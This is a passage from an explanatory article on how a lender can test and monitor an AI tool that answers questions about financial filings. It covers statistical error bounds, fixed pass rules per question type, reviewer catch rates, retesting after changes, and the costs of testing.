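A tester can remove a filing to check whether the tool asks for the evidence it needs. Zhong and colleagues tested this ability at 680 points from past risk reviews, where a model had to decide whether to proceed or ask for more evidence. Qwen3.7-Max asked in only 57.8% of the cases where the human reviewer had asked. When it did, its request matched a real gap 87.7% of the time, so it asked for useful evidence in about half of those cases.

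Most models instead asked for more information too often. They agreed with the reviewers much more often when the reviewers asked for more than when the reviewers proceeded. The lender therefore has to include complete sets of filings in the test too, because a tool that always asks for more would score perfectly on the incomplete ones.

Repeated runs don't replace new questions. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The lender cares about the wider population, since its analysts will ask about filings that weren't in the test. The uncertainty in that estimate has two parts:

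```
variance = B/n + W/(n × k)
```

Here n is the number of questions and k is the number of runs per question. B measures how much the tool's accuracy differs between questions, and W measures how much its results vary between runs of the same question. Suppose a tool is 95% accurate, with B = 0.0400 and W = 0.0075. Running 1,000 questions once each gives a standard error of 0.69 percentage points. Running each of them five times reduces it only to 0.64, but running 5,000 different questions once each would reduce it to 0.31.

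Treating repeated runs as separate questions can make a result look far more certain than it is. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing test results, cites earlier work in which the correct standard errors were sometimes more than three times the usual ones. If the standard error is three times larger, the test is only as precise as one with a ninth as many answers, all independent.

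### Test the whole process

The test should cover every step from the analyst's question to the number the analyst would use, including the search, the extraction, the code, the automatic checks and any human review. Lonkar advises counting crashes, timeouts and unreadable answers instead of dropping them. A tool that answers 90% of questions and gets 98% of those right gives the analyst a correct answer 88% of the time.

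When an answer is wrong, the lender can find the cause by rerunning the question with more help each time. The lender first supplies the right page. If the answer is still wrong, the lender also supplies the right figures. If it is wrong even then, the problem is in the formula, the code or the final formatting. These reruns don't change the score.

The lender also has to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, because its limits of 2% and 10% depend on that share. It can plant known errors in the answers that reviewers see. If they find 30 out of 60, the estimate is 50%, with a range of about 37% to 63%. The limit for leverage could then be from 1.6% to 2.7%.

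Lonkar suggests recording four outcomes: errors that reviewers correct, errors they accept, right answers they change unnecessarily, and cases they pass to someone else. A reviewer who catches many errors but also makes correct answers wrong may add little.

A realistic trial of reviewers takes time. If 5% of the answers contain planted errors, reviewers must read 1,200 answers to encounter 60 with errors, which takes 240 hours at 12 minutes per answer. The lender could save time by planting errors in more of the answers, but reviewers who keep finding errors will look harder than they would in ordinary work, so the measured catch rate would probably be too high.

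### Fix the pass rule in advance

Before the test, the lender writes down what will happen in each cell. If the 95% upper bound is within the limit, analysts may use the answers without routine review. If it is above the limit but no higher than 20%, a person must review each answer. If it is above 20%, the tool won't answer that kind of question.

| Cell | Wrong answers | Error rate | 95% upper bound | Limit | Result |
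|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year growth | 3 of 300 | 1.0% | 3% | 10% | No routine review |
| One-year growth, mixed units | 4 of 130 | 3.1% | 7% | 10% | No routine review |
| Compound growth | 12 of 120 | 10.0% | 16% | 10% | Review |
| Basic leverage | 2 of 200 | 1.0% | 3% | 2% | Review |
| Adjusted leverage | 9 of 130 | 6.9% | 12% | 2% | Review |
| Leverage against a changing limit | 18 of 120 | 15.0% | 21% | 2% | No answer |

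The tool's accuracy is 97.1% when each type of question is weighted by how often the lender asks it. Reporting only that figure would hide the 15% error rate on changing limits, where mistakes may do the most harm.

The lender should plan the size of each cell in advance, because it made the basic leverage cell too small for its own rule. The tool got 1% of the answers in that cell wrong, which is below the 2% limit. But with 200 questions, it could pass only by making no mistakes, and a tool with a true error rate of 1% would do that about 13% of the time.

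If the lender keeps adding questions until the tool passes, a bad tool is more likely to get through. A tool exactly at the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing one test, but about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. The lender should either plan a larger test with new questions or use a method that accounts for repeated checks of the results.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for bounding the probability that the next answer contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. A classic estimate of this probability divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of trials. If three types appeared once each in 1,000 representative questions, the estimate would be 0.3%. Li and colleagues calculate an upper bound that remains valid however often the tester checks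 it, so testing can stop when the bound is low enough. A low bound means that new kinds of failure are rare, but they could still be expensive.

Because this lender decides on each cell separately, testing more cells also raises the risk of at least one false pass. If all six cells had error rates exactly at their limits, that risk would be about 26%. If the lender instead released the tool only when all six cells passed, one bad cell would stop the release at least 95% of the time. To keep the combined risk at 5% while still deciding separately, the lender could require stronger evidence in each cell. Showing a failure rate under 1% would then take 477 clean answers per cell instead of 299.

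The lender should also report errors by severity. Suppose it gives a formatting slip a weight of 1, an ordinary wrong number 10 and a missed breach 100. A tool with 40 formatting slips and 8 wrong numbers scores 120. A tool with 10 wrong numbers and 5 missed breaches scores 600, with less than a third as many errors. When the score is averaged over many harmless answers, a few serious errors can still have little effect on it. Lonkar therefore recommends a separate limit on critical errors that applies regardless of the other results.

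### Retest after changes and monitor the tool in use

Lonkar's list of reasons to test again includes changes to the model, the prompt, the software that reads documents, the rules for converting units, the automatic checks and the thresholds for review. Even a small edit to a prompt could change which year the tool uses as the base for growth. The lender should record the version of every part and, if the vendor allows it, keep the same model version until a replacement has passed the test.

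A replacement may not need to be better than the old version, especially if it is cheaper or faster. Hong and colleagues describe a noninferiority test, which checks whether a new model is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. Suppose the lender sets the margin at one percentage point and gives both versions the same 1,000 questions. The new version corrects 10 of the old version's errors but gets 14 questions wrong that the old version answered correctly.

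The difference is only 0.4 points, but even if all the questions were independent, the new version could be as much as 1.2 points worse, so it doesn't pass. The lender would need more questions or a better version. It should also repeat the comparison in important cells, since a model could improve on simple growth calculations and get worse on leverage ratios.

Before analysts rely on the tool, the lender can run it in shadow mode, where it answers real questions but nobody uses the answers. This can reveal problems the test missed, such as analysts uploading the wrong filing. Lonkar then recommends starting with human review of the answers and automating only a few low-risk types of question at first. The lender also needs a way to return to the last approved version if something goes wrong.

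Once the tool is in use, the lender can estimate its error rate by rechecking a random sample of answers. Complaints from analysts won't reveal the rate, because analysts don't notice silent errors. If the lender checks 30 answers a week, it will check 390 a quarter. With an error rate of 3%, about 12 of them should be wrong. If the lender investigates whenever it finds 19 or more errors in a quarter, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of quarters while the rate stays at 3%, and it will detect a doubling of the rate about 85% of the time.

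The average error rate can also rise when the tool hasn't changed. Suppose the lender lets the tool answer questions about changing limits after all, and these grow from 3% to 15% of the total while simple growth questions fall by the same amount. The overall error rate would rise from 2.9% to 4.6%, so the lender should update the shares in its grid regularly.

Official advice on this stage is incomplete. NIST (2026) reviewed the literature and held three workshops on monitoring AI after deployment. It found many open questions and repeated calls for more guidance, including on field studies and incident monitoring.

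### Does such a test cost too much or date too fast?

The answer key is the main expense. If two people spend 15 minutes each on 1,000 questions, and a third spends half an hour on each of 100 disagreements, the work takes 550 hours and costs $55,000 at $100 an hour. The original questions, altered versions and repeats add up to 2,600 runs. Even at the $4.83 per test that Claude Fable 5.2 cost on Vals AI's finance leaderboard, these would add only about $12,600. The total would be roughly $68,000, not including the trial of reviewers.

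Whether the test is worthwhile depends on what the lender would do without it. If the lender trusted every answer, it would accept about 148 wrong leverage ratios a year at the error rates in the table, at a cost of $296,000. If it reviewed every answer, the test would let it stop reviewing 6,000 growth calculations a year, which would save $120,000 in analysts' time and let through about $18,000 worth of errors. A lender that already knew which answers to review would gain much less, but it would need a test or a long record of checked answers to know which ones those were.

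A new model makes the old score obsolete, but the lender can keep its grid, pass rule and most of its questions. It needs to replace some questions as filings and answers enter training data. Replacing a quarter of the questions each year would cost about $13,750.

Shared tests could reduce the cost further. NIST has started a program that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Researchers and experts can contribute a dataset and receive results for leading models on it. These results could help a lender choose a model, though the lender would still have to test its own search, code and review process.

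A small firm can test a narrower claim. If a tool answers 59 independent questions about one-year growth without a failure, the firm can show that the tool's error rate on that task is below 5%, then have a person review everything else. Even the large lender's test is too small when errors must happen less than once in 1,000 answers, because 1,000 questions without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%. The lender would need fixed formulas, mandatory source checks or a person's independent calculation.
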